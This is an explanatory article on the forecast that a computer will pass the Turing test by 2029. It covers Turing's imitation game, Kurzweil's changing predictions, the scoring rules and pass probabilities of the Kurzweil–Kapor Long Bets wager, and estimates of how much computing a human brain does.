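# Predictions that computers will pass the Turing test by 2029, and the forecasting behind them

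## The Turing test and the forecasts that it would be passed by 2029

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through text alone. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass it by 2029. Since 2002 he has had a $20,000 bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

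The forecast gives a clear date, but the event it predicts is less clear, which makes the forecast harder to check. Turing explained his game carefully but left several of its conditions open, and Kurzweil has described what a pass would mean in more than one way.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game played by three people. A man and a woman sit apart from a judge, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking them questions. The answers are typed so that the judge can't identify them by their voices. The man tries to make the judge take him for the woman. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth.

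Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In this version, the three-party test, the judge questions a machine and a real person, called the human foil, and must say which is the machine. The judge may ask about anything, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and a chess endgame. But the judge cannot demand a physical demonstration, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. The machine may lie or pretend to be less capable than it is. In one of Turing's examples, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the machine waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is 100 too low.

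Turing's criterion for success was whether the judge would decide wrongly as often with the machine as in the game between a man and a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, takes this to mean that the man–woman game is part of the scoring. An experimenter would run both games many times and compare the errors. Suppose judges pick out the man correctly in 65% of games. The machine then passes if judges identify it correctly no more than 65% of the time, so it needs a win rate (the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human) of at least 35%. If the men fooled their judges half the time, the machine would need 50%. The pass mark therefore depends on how well men can imitate women by typing, which is unknown until someone runs the game.

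Some commentators have concluded from the same passage that the machine, too, has to impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely. Later in the paper Turing has a man play the foil, and in 1952 he said the machine's task was to pretend to be a man.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) review attempts to run Turing's game and point out that he set no length for it. His paper also did not specify who should judge. In a radio discussion in 1952, he said the judge should not be an expert on machines and suggested a jury that would question one contestant at a time, but he did not work out the details. He never explained why he left so much open, but it was probably because of the kind of question he was asking. He responded to the suggestion that someone might simply try the experiment on the computers of 1950 by saying he wanted to know whether any *imaginable*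 computer would do well. Answering that question does not require a time limit or rules for choosing judges, but settling a bet does, so Kurzweil and Kapor had to write their own rules.

Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, but he conceded that a machine might fail because it thought in a way very unlike a person's. On Copeland's reading, passing is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence, disputed in 1956 that passing was sufficient. They imagined a machine with a stored reply to every possible input, which would pass by looking up its answers. Copeland responds that no real computer could hold or search such a table, and that Turing needed his principle to be true only in the actual world. This seems right about the table, but it gives less protection against simple tricks in a short game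 with a tolerant judge. Most of the later disputes about the test have arisen over such games.

### Turing's own forecast

Turing's paper contains both a criterion for passing the test and a forecast, and people often confuse the two. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct verdict after five minutes of questioning, which means the computer would win at least 30% of the time. This was a guess about how far machines would have progressed by about 2000, not a standard for passing. In 2014, the organisers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death relied on the 70% figure when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin and colleagues reject the announcement because it treated the forecast as the criterion.

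In support, Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, or bits. He favored the lower end and supposed that the brain used most of its capacity to retain visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 bits, at least when the foil was blind. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. The computer then running at Manchester stored about 165,000 bits, roughly one six-thousandth of the 10^9 he had in mind, though he thought 10^7 was already practicable. He was not worried about speed, because the parts of existing machines that he compared to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

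That left the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if nothing went into the waste-paper basket. The multiplication is easy to reproduce:

1,000 digits × 60 people × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

This is roughly enough to fill the store. But Turing assumed the fifty years and calculated the number of programmers from it. The calculation therefore makes the schedule look conceivable but does not derive the date. Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. He admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view.

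Turing sounded more cautious in a January 1952 BBC discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson than he had two years earlier. When Newman raised the case of a test with "no questions barred", Turing answered that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance, which means 2052 or later. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who describes the discussion in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, therefore calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the start of this century. The two remarks need not conflict, because a 30% win rate over five minutes with an average judge is much easier to achieve than holding out under unrestricted questioning. Turing may well have expected the first to come half a century before the second.

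The success Turing forecast in 1950 had not come by 2000. The main public contest of the period was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019 and gave a bronze medal each year to the best chatbot entered. According to Temtsin and colleagues, it also offered a silver medal, with $25,000, for fooling half the judges in a three-party test, and a gold medal, with $100,000, for a harder version. Nobody ever won either. The silver medal required fooling a larger share of judges than Turing's 30%, so the lack of winners does not by itself show that his forecast was wrong. But the earliest claim to have met his figure that Temtsin and colleagues discuss dates from 2014.

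The early contests show how much the topic and the judges mattered. At the first, in Boston in 1991, each program could stick to a single subject, and PC Therapist 3 fooled judges in the category of "whimsical conversation". Kurzweil, who had been invited onto the prize committee, asked the organisers to drop whimsy as a topic. In *The virtual book revisited*, a February 1993 magazine column that he reposted in 2024, he argued that a judge can connect almost any whimsical reply to the question, so the intelligence on display is mostly the judge's.

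Turing had expected the engineering to be adequate and had called the problem "mainly one of programming". He was right. By 2000, an ordinary compact disc held about five times as much as a store of 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), but no one had written a program that could pass the test.

### How the date became 2029

People forecast human-level machines before Kurzweil predicted 2029, and their forecasts do not all concern the same event. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Such a robot would have to handle the physical world as well as conversation, so a computer could pass for human in typed chat long before anyone built one.

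Kurzweil's first published forecast about the test itself was a range. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in a passage available separately as Kurzweil's *Passing the Turing Test*, he argued that the pass would not happen on a single day, and he distinguished four levels:

- At level 1, separate programs arguably match people in narrow areas such as chess or diagnosis. He placed 1990 here.
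- At level 2, programs have clearly reached human performance across many such tasks, and people rely on them. He expected this around the end of the century.
- At level 3, a single system arguably passes the full test, amid considerable dispute about the method. He expected the first reports between 2000 and 2010, and controversy for several decades afterwards.
- At level 4, no reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass. He put this "sometime between 2020 and 2070".

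Kurzweil drafted a newspaper story for level 3. In it, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of the field, dismisses the result as hype and offers himself as judge. Kurzweil thought the technology for such a claim was nearly available in 1990, if the judges were naive enough and the conversations short enough. The 2014 announcement came a few years later than he forecast but otherwise closely fits his description.

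Kurzweil's verdict on Turing is more doubtful. He took level 4 to be what Turing had in mind for 2000, and calculated that Turing's prediction would be wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 (70 to 120 years instead of the predicted 50). But Turing's fifty years referred to a five-minute test with a 70% chance of detection, which is far easier to meet than level 4, a pass that no informed person disputes. Turing's 1952 radio remark is a better comparison for level 4, and its date of 2052 or later overlaps with Kurzweil's own range.

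By the end of the decade the range had become a year. His statements since then are these:

- **1999.** In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he predicted a pass by 2029. He later described the event, in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, as an AI that can communicate by text "indistinguishably from a human".
- **2005.** In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected computers to pass "by the end of the 2020s", once both the hardware and the software needed to emulate human intelligence were available. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, quote the sentence, in which he adds that a pass would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans".
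- **2024, the book.** Kurzweil repeated the date and said it had not changed since 1999. He now specified a "valid" Turing test, and noted that the rules of his bet with Kapor were much more difficult than other interpretations.
- **June 2024.** The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) had understood from an interview that Kurzweil was moving his prediction for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a later year, perhaps 2032. Kurzweil wrote to him on 22 June that he had neither revised nor redefined it. He still expected, by 2029, an AI able to perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". His remark in the interview had been about matching the best human poets, which he considered a higher bar that might take longer.
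- **September 2026.** The Hungarian news site itmania.hu, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reported on the 24th that Kurzweil was keeping to about 2029 for human-level AI. The article draws on the 2024 book and has no newly dated statement from him.

The predicted year has remained 2029 for a quarter of a century, but the description of what should happen then has changed. The 1999 prediction, as Kurzweil retells it, concerns a conversation. In the 2005 sentence, the conversation is evidence of intelligence equal to a human's. In the June 2024 email, the prediction is about AGI and does not mention the test. The Hungarian article describes even the 1999 prediction as one of human-level AI.

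Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test and reaching human-level AI as the same event, or nearly the same. He argues that an AI that passes a valid test must have mastered language and common sense as humans have. It would also have to hide how far it exceeded people in other areas, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. He also defends his date for the Turing test with forecasts of other things. In his 2024 book he contrasts it with a 2018 survey of AI experts, whose combined forecast put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, and he reports that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029.

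Equating a pass with general intelligence is justified only if the test is demanding enough. A long interrogation by well-prepared judges might well expose any important gap in a machine's abilities, so passing it would be good evidence of general intelligence. Five minutes with an average judge could not expose every such gap. A system able to do an educated person's intellectual work might also fail the test because it was poor at pretending to have had a childhood. A computer could therefore pass some version of the test by 2029 without satisfying the definition in the email to Marcus, or satisfy that definition and fail the test used for the bet.

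### What the forecast is made of

To arrive at a particular year, Kurzweil estimates how much computing a human brain does, projects when computers of that power will be available at a low price, and assumes that the software will be ready at about the same time. The first two steps give the year. If the brain is R times as fast as today's machine, and machines double in speed every T years, they will match the brain after T × log₂R years.

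An early version appears in the 1993 column. Kurzweil recalled writing in November 1992 that a neural computer from the Japanese company Ricoh, which simulated 128 million neural connections per second, was 150 million times slower than the brain, and that machines would close the gap by 2019. He then wished he had said 2020, to avoid implying such precision. Kurzweil does not show the calculation, but a factor of 150 million is about 27 doublings, and 2019 was 27 years away, so the date implies one doubling every year. The same column cites Moore's law for computer chips, with a doubling every eighteen months. At that pace, 27 doublings take about forty years and the date slips to around 2033, unless separate improvements in several aspects of the technology multiply together. The example gives some idea of how far a small change in the assumed rate can move the date.

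This arithmetic does not show when the software will be ready. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the rest to come from studying how the brain works, where he saw the tools and data improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that he shows software progress to be fast only in a loose sense. He does not measure it in years or compare it with the hardware schedule, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time.

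## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and what counts as passing

Kurzweil and Kapor settled many of the conditions that Turing had left open. Kurzweil drafted the rules of the bet in consultation with Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and the rules appeared on Kurzweil's website in April 2002 as *A Wager on the Turing Test*. They set the length of the interviews, the number of judges and the score the computer needs. A committee has to work out the rest, including some points that could decide who wins.

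### The stakes

The wager was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public register of bets about the future. The foundation is a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets out both men's arguments. Kapor is formally the predictor, with the prediction that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil is the challenger.

The entry gives the stakes as $20,000. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), the *Wired* article that introduced the first long bets, gives $10,000, which is probably what each man put in, because Long Bets allows only even odds.

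The money goes to the winner's chosen charity, which is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for Kapor and the Kurzweil Foundation for Kurzweil. Long Bets treats the stakes as a donation and invests them. Half of the growth pays for running the service and half is added to the prize, so the charity may receive considerably more than the original sum. Long Now cannot legally guarantee that it will honor the winner's choice of charity, though it has an obvious interest in doing so.

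### The committee, the judges and the foils

A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or designate someone to take it, and these two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, Long Now appoints someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position. If either bettor is unavailable, Long Now also fills his seat, and must look for the person who best represents the views in his essay for the bet.

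The committee selects three judges and three human foils, specifies the equipment, and writes the instructions for everyone, including the computer. It also decides how to break its own deadlocks. Its main duty is to prevent cheating. When the general rules don't cover something, it has to follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can, but many of the gaps in the rules exist because Turing didn't address those points.

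The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. They need no particular qualifications, although both bettors assumed good judges in their essays. Kurzweil's argument that only human-level intelligence could pass depends on a competent judge, and Kapor imagined the computer facing "a smart judge bent on exposing it". The rules would let a committee choose three people who had hardly ever used a chatbot or three researchers who study the mistakes chatbots make, and the computer's chances would be very different in the two cases.

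The rules require every committee member, judge and foil to be a "Human", defined as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced. The definition excludes neural implants, genetic enhancement beyond the human level of 2001, and the use of an external computer. A judge therefore can't look up a candidate's claims or run the answers through software that detects machine-written text. Taken literally, the definition might also exclude anyone who relies on a computer in daily life, which would leave very few eligible people. Kurzweil and Kapor presumably meant to exclude only computer help during the test, though the rules don't specify this.

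The computer can use any nonbiological technology, including simulated neurons, as long as it contains no person or living neurons. The rules set no limit on its size or cost and do not cover internet use.

### Twenty-four hours of interviews

In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and the three foils for two hours each. They exchange typed messages, as in the instant messaging of 2001.

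3 judges × 4 candidates × 2 hours = 24 hours

Each judge spends eight hours asking questions, and the computer has to imitate a human for six. A single interview lasts two hours, 24 times as long as the five minutes in Turing's forecast. The full event that the committee organizes, called a session, must contain at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews.

The human foils and the computer all try to seem as human as possible, and none of them has to tell the truth about their past. The computer needs this freedom because it could not pass if it were honest about its origins. But Kurzweil thought the foils would have an advantage because they can draw on their own lives, while the machine must invent a life and keep it coherent, which he thought most people could not do convincingly. In a March 2025 podcast interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025), he still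 named a consistent personality as something machines had not quite achieved.

The rules do not specify whether the three judges may compare notes before they vote. This could matter a lot, because judges who talked to each other would quickly catch a machine that had told one of them it grew up in Ohio and another that it grew up in Leeds.

### The two pass conditions

After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and also ranks the four of them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

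- **Votes.** At least two of the three judges call it human.
- **Ranks.** Its median rank, which is the middle one of its three ranks, equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

Here is an invented trial. Each cell gives the judge's verdict and rank.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | "Human" votes | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | human, 2 | human, 3 | machine, 1 | 2 | 2 |
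| Foil A | human, 4 | human, 2 | human, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil B | human, 3 | human, 4 | human, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil C | machine, 1 | machine, 1 | human, 2 | 1 | 1 |

The computer meets the vote condition because two judges took it for a person. But its median rank of 2 is higher than only one foil's, so it fails the rank condition and therefore the trial. The result would have changed if one judge had reversed their opinion about which of two candidates seemed slightly more human. If Judge 1 had ranked the computer third and Foil B second, the computer's median would have been 3, equal to Foil A's, and it would have passed.

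The chance of meeting the vote condition is simple to calculate. If each judge independently calls the computer human with probability *p*, the chance that at least two of them do so is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

This gives 0.50 when *p* is 0.5, 0.78 when *p* is 0.7, and 0.22 when *p* is 0.3. A machine that fooled only three judges in ten would therefore meet this condition in about one trial in five.

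The rank condition is harder for a good machine. If a computer is exactly as convincing as the foils, the judges in effect rank the four candidates at random. The computer needs to finish first or second, so its chance would be one half if the medians never tied. Ties count in its favor, so the true figure is a little higher.

The exact figure comes from counting cases. Three judges can give the computer 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations of ranks:

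- In 32 of them its median is 3 or 4, and it always meets the condition. A foil can beat a median of 3 only if two judges rank that foil first, and there are not enough judges for this to happen to two foils.
- In 22 its median is 2. It then meets the condition 2 times in 11, when enough foils have medians as low as its own.
- In the other 10 its median is 1, and it always fails.

The total is 32/64 + (22/64 × 2/11) = 9/16, or about 56%. This is an upper limit on the chance of passing the whole trial, since the computer must also meet the vote condition. If each judge names exactly one machine and ranks it last, the vote condition makes no difference, because a computer that two judges ranked last has already failed on ranks. If judges may suspect several candidates at once, the chance falls. With *p* = 0.7 and votes unrelated to ranks, it would be 0.78 × 0.56, or about 44%. In practice,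 a judge who calls a candidate human will usually rank it higher too, so the chance would be between 44% and 56%.

A real person who took the computer's place and was exactly as convincing as the foils would therefore fail a single trial at least 44% of the time. The conditions aren't absurd, because passing requires the candidate to do at least as well as two of the three foils, which is more than avoiding proof that it is a machine. But with only three judges, the ranking depends heavily on luck.

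### How the trials add up

Repeating the trial reduces the effect of luck, and the rules require at least three trials in a session, but they do not specify how to combine the results. The computer might need to pass every trial, most of them, or only one. The committee could also pool all the votes and ranks.

The choice makes a large difference. The next table gives the chances of passing for three computers. The first is indistinguishable from the foils, so each judge picks it as the machine 25% of the time. Judges pick the second 50% of the time and the third 75% of the time. The calculation assumes that each judge picks one participant as the machine and ranks it last, that a computer the judge does not pick is equally likely to get any other rank, and that all judges and trials are independent.

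| How often a judge picks the computer as the machine | Passes one trial | Passes at least one of three | Passes at least two of three | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (chance) | 56% | 92% | 59% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 75% | 9% | 24% | 2% | under 0.1% |

If a computer has to succeed in only one of three trials, it will probably pass even if judges catch it half the time. If it has to succeed in all three, even a perfect imitation of a person will probably fail. Requiring two of three separates good machines from mediocre ones more fairly, but a perfect imitation would still fail in about four sessions out of ten.

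The wording of the rules slightly favors Kurzweil. The rules describe the two conditions for a single set of interviews and a single set of three verdicts, and a computer that meets both "will be deemed to have passed the Turing Test". Read literally, this means one successful trial would settle the bet. But then there would be little reason to require at least three trials, so Kurzweil and Kapor more likely had some form of majority in mind. The committee can fill in missing details, and it would be sensible to do so before anyone knows the votes.

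The rules also leave unclear whether each trial needs new judges and foils. If the same six people took part every time, the trials would not be independent. A judge who found a weakness in the computer in the first trial could use it again in the second, and an especially unconvincing foil would help the computer in every trial.

### Sessions before the deadline

Any member of the committee, or Long Now, may call a session before the final one in 2029. Whoever calls it selects or provides the computer. A committee member who wants an early session must also pay for it or raise the money. Long Now can decline to hold more than two early sessions if it decides that more would be too much administrative work. The rules imply a final session in 2029 but do not specify who pays for it.

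A failed early session doesn't formally hurt Kurzweil, because he wins the bet if a computer passes at any time before the deadline. Extra attempts could help him a great deal. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the indistinguishable computer in the table has a 59% chance of passing a single session but a 93% chance of passing at least one of three. Kapor can also call sessions, and if he chose a weak computer, its session would apparently still count toward the two that Long Now has to accept.

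Nobody appears to have held a session by late 2026, and Long Now does not seem to have announced a date for one. Traders on the prediction-market site Manifold discussed the lack of a visible plan in the comments on *AGI When?*. One of them thought the rules commit Long Now to holding a test in 2029 at least. The same trader expected Kurzweil to lose by the letter of the rules, because no company would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. That claim seems too strong, since researchers have already had language models pose as people in much shorter tests. But someone does have to prepare a computer to keep up the pretence for six hours per trial, and an ordinary commercial chatbot may not be suitable without that work.

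### How the bet could end

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins, and Long Bets allows no partial wins. Under these rules, Kapor would win if the committee never met or no one funded a test session, even if machines that could pass existed.

A published experiment cannot win the bet for Kurzweil by itself. According to a second market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by Long Now would count. This is a fair reading of the bet's own rules, but it overlooks the register's general rules. Under those, the bet is settled if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. Long Now adjudicates only if they disagree or one of them has died. Kapor could therefore concede because of someone else's experiment, and Kurzweil could concede without a final session.

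After the announcement in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Long Now asked on Twitter whether that test had been rigorous enough to settle the bet. Kapor replied, "Not at all." *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports the exchange and Kurzweil's view. He found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

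Kurzweil described such a period again in the 2025 podcast. He said that the Turing test was "not very well defined" and that he had expected about five years in which some people would say machines were passing and others would not believe it. He thought that period had begun and that by 2029 everyone would accept that computers had passed. It is odd for him to call the test poorly defined, since he had written six definitions and two scoring rules to make it precise. He also replaces the bet's criterion with general agreement, much like level 4 in his 1990 scheme. Such agreement might persuade Kapor to concede, but it is not part of the scoring.

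The two men can also change the rules. They may do so by agreement, or the committee may if either of them is unavailable, but only on one of four grounds:

- The rules are inconsistent with each other.
- They conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine.
- They are unfair.
- They are infeasible to implement.

In July 2020, Kurzweil reposted the rules, *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), without amendments.

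Of the grounds for amending the rules, Turing's intent leaves the most room for argument. If the judges identify a computer only because it is too quick and knows too much, it fails, because imitating a person includes imitating a person's limits. Someone on Kurzweil's side could reply that the test is meant to detect human-level intelligence, and that this machine failed for having more than that. Traders on Manifold debated this case, and one argued that the machine should lose because Kapor's essay is about the difficulty of imitating a person precisely. That is the better reading, and Kurzweil himself accepts that the machine will have to hide some of its abilities. As long as both men are available, any amendment also needs Kapor's consent.

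### The Metaculus version

People who forecast AI progress often use another demanding version of the test. The question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), on the forecasting site Metaculus, defines each adjective in its title. A test is *long* if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is *informed* if all the judges and human foils have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. It is *adversarial* if the judges make an honest effort to unmask the AI and the foils make an honest effort to show that they are human.

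| | The bet | The Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours per interview | At least two consecutive hours |
| Medium | Typed messages | Any, as long as it allows natural language |
| Judges | Three, with no required expertise | Any number, all experts on AI and its failures |
| Human foils | Three, unknown to the judges | Any number, with the same expertise as the judges |
| Pass mark | Two of three judges say "human", and the median rank matches or beats that of two foils | At least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the foils |
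| Who decides | The bettors if they agree, otherwise Long Now | Metaculus administrators, from a credible published report |
| Closing date | End of 2029 | 2100 |

The Metaculus version has stricter requirements for the people taking part but a more lenient scoring rule. With three judges and three foils, the AI would pass if two judges each ranked it above at least one foil. The computer in the invented trial, ranked 2, 3 and 1, fails the bet but would meet this threshold. An AI indistinguishable from the foils would meet it 84% of the time, compared with at most 56% for a single trial of the bet.

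The requirement for experts probably matters more than the difference in scoring, at least while AI systems have weaknesses that specialists know how to find. Expert foils add to the difficulty because they can deliberately answer in ways they know an AI would find hard to copy. But the committee for the bet could also choose experts, and if it did, the bet would be the harder test.

Any research group could also run a qualifying test for the Metaculus question and publish the result, without a committee or Kapor's agreement. Barnett (2020) had already posed a separate question about the bet itself on the same site, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The answers could differ, because an AI might pass a long, informed, adversarial test in a university laboratory in 2028 and Kurzweil could still lose the bet.

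## Estimates of how much computing a human brain does

Kurzweil's date depends on an estimate of brain-equivalent computing, the speed a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Nobody can measure this speed directly, because a brain doesn't run a computer's instructions. Each neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. When the combined signals are strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fiber to its synapses with other neurons. Anyone estimating the brain's speed in calculations per second (cps) must choose which of these events to count and how many calculations to assign to each.

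Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons and multiplied by how often they act. Moravec avoided most of this counting by taking a piece of the brain whose job a computer program could already do, working out how much computing the program needed, and scaling up to the whole brain. Their estimates run from 10^12 to 10^19 calculations per second, a ten-million-fold range. But a hundredfold error shifts the predicted date for the hardware by less than the time computing power takes to double seven times.

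### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it unusually well and because robots need programs that do similar work. Its roughly 100 million neurons feed an optic nerve of about a million fibers. Each fiber signals differences in brightness in one small patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion).

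The calculation has three steps:

- The retina makes about a million of these detections per image and handles about ten images per second.
- A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

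The ratio of brain volume to retina volume is rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. If it were exactly a centimeter square, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimeters and the brain would be only 30,000 times as large. A ratio of 75,000 would give an estimate of 7.5 × 10^13. These differences are small for estimates of the brain's computing.

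It matters more that he scaled by volume at all. In an account of how his forecasts changed, Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives three successive figures:

- **10^12, written up in 1974.** He estimated the number of switching operations in the brain and compared them with switching in computer circuits.
- **10^13, in the mid-1980s.** He started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons.
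- **10^14, in the 1990s.** He kept the retina but scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Scaling by volume assumes that a larger neuron does proportionally more computing, which is plausible because it has room for more connections, but the retina comparison can't test this. Scaling by neuron count is also uncertain. Moravec's 1998 paper gives the brain 100 billion neurons, 1,000 times as many as the retina, which would yield 10^12. His figure of 10^13 implies a ratio of 10,000, so he must have used different counts in the 1980s or adjusted the result. The same retina and program can therefore produce estimates from 10^12 to 10^14.

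The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, shows how much it matters whether an estimate scales computing by neuron count or by volume. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, points out that the cerebellum contains three-quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume. Scaling by neuron count would therefore assign it about three-quarters of the brain's computing, while scaling by volume would assign it about a tenth.

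Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second was for programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, not for a simulation of every neuron. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few for a cell that can produce 1,000 precisely timed spikes in that second. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), which summarizes his 1998 book, accordingly describes the figure as 100 million MIPS of "efficient computation".

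Whether the retina can stand in for the rest of the brain is a harder question. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the available estimates for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He gives limited weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because it differs from other brain tissue and partly because it is unclear how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does. The retina may do more than detect edges and motion. Some estimates based on more recent neural-network models of retinal cells are higher, though he regards them as weak evidence too.

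An estimate can avoid relying on the retina by starting from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images from the eyes. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 arithmetic operations to classify a picture, which is 10^11 per second at Moravec's ten images per second. If the network did the job of 1% of the brain, matching the whole brain would take 10^13 operations per second. If it did the job of 0.1%, the total would be 10^14. Nobody knows the right percentage, because neuroscientists don't know everything the visual cortex does.

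### Moravec's cross-checks

Moravec thought computer chess supported his figure. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when processing chess moves, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched.

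The match is weak support for Moravec's estimate, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain used its computing power to play chess. If the brain were a hundred times faster than Moravec thought, the match would imply an efficiency of one in 3,000 instead of one in 30. That seems no less plausible, since the brain did not evolve to play chess.

Moravec also checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS against the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which also implies about 100 million MIPS for the brain. But one byte per synapse is a guess, and Moravec lists machines that depart from the usual ratio, such as video processors and time-lapse security cameras.

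Estimates of the brain's memory also vary widely. In *About The Author*, a self-interview on the website for his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil puts the requirement at about 20 billion bytes, one five-thousandth of Moravec's figure. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes, 500,000 times Kurzweil's figure, to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Because memory estimates vary so much, it means little when one of them agrees with an estimate of the brain's speed.

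### Counting connections

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book with the 2029 prediction, Kurzweil estimated how much computing the brain does by multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and by the transactions per second at each connection. A transaction is one signal crossing a connection and affecting the neuron on the other side.

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 transactions per second = 2 × 10^16 cps

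The neuron count is the most reliable figure in this calculation. Carlsmith cites about 86 billion, which would lower the result by only 14%. The rate of 200 per second is less certain. It fits how fast neurons can operate, which Kurzweil put at several hundred cycles per second in his 2024 book, but the calculation should use the average rate across all connections, including the many that are quiet at any moment. If the average connection passed one signal per second, the same multiplication would give 10^14, Moravec's estimate.

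The value of a transaction is at least as uncertain. In an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil gives two figures for two kinds of simulation. A functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does, needs about 10^16 cps. A simulation of the important nonlinear behavior of every neuron and connection needs far more. (Behavior is nonlinear when the response isn't proportional to the input, as when a neuron does nothing until its inputs reach a threshold and then fires.) For this he rounds the transaction rate down to 100 per second and allows 1,000 calculations for each one:

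10^11 × 10^3 × 10^2 × 10^3 = 10^19 cps

Without the final factor, the result is 10^16, the same as his functional estimate. So his two figures differ only in whether reproducing the effect of one signal at one synapse takes one calculation or a thousand.

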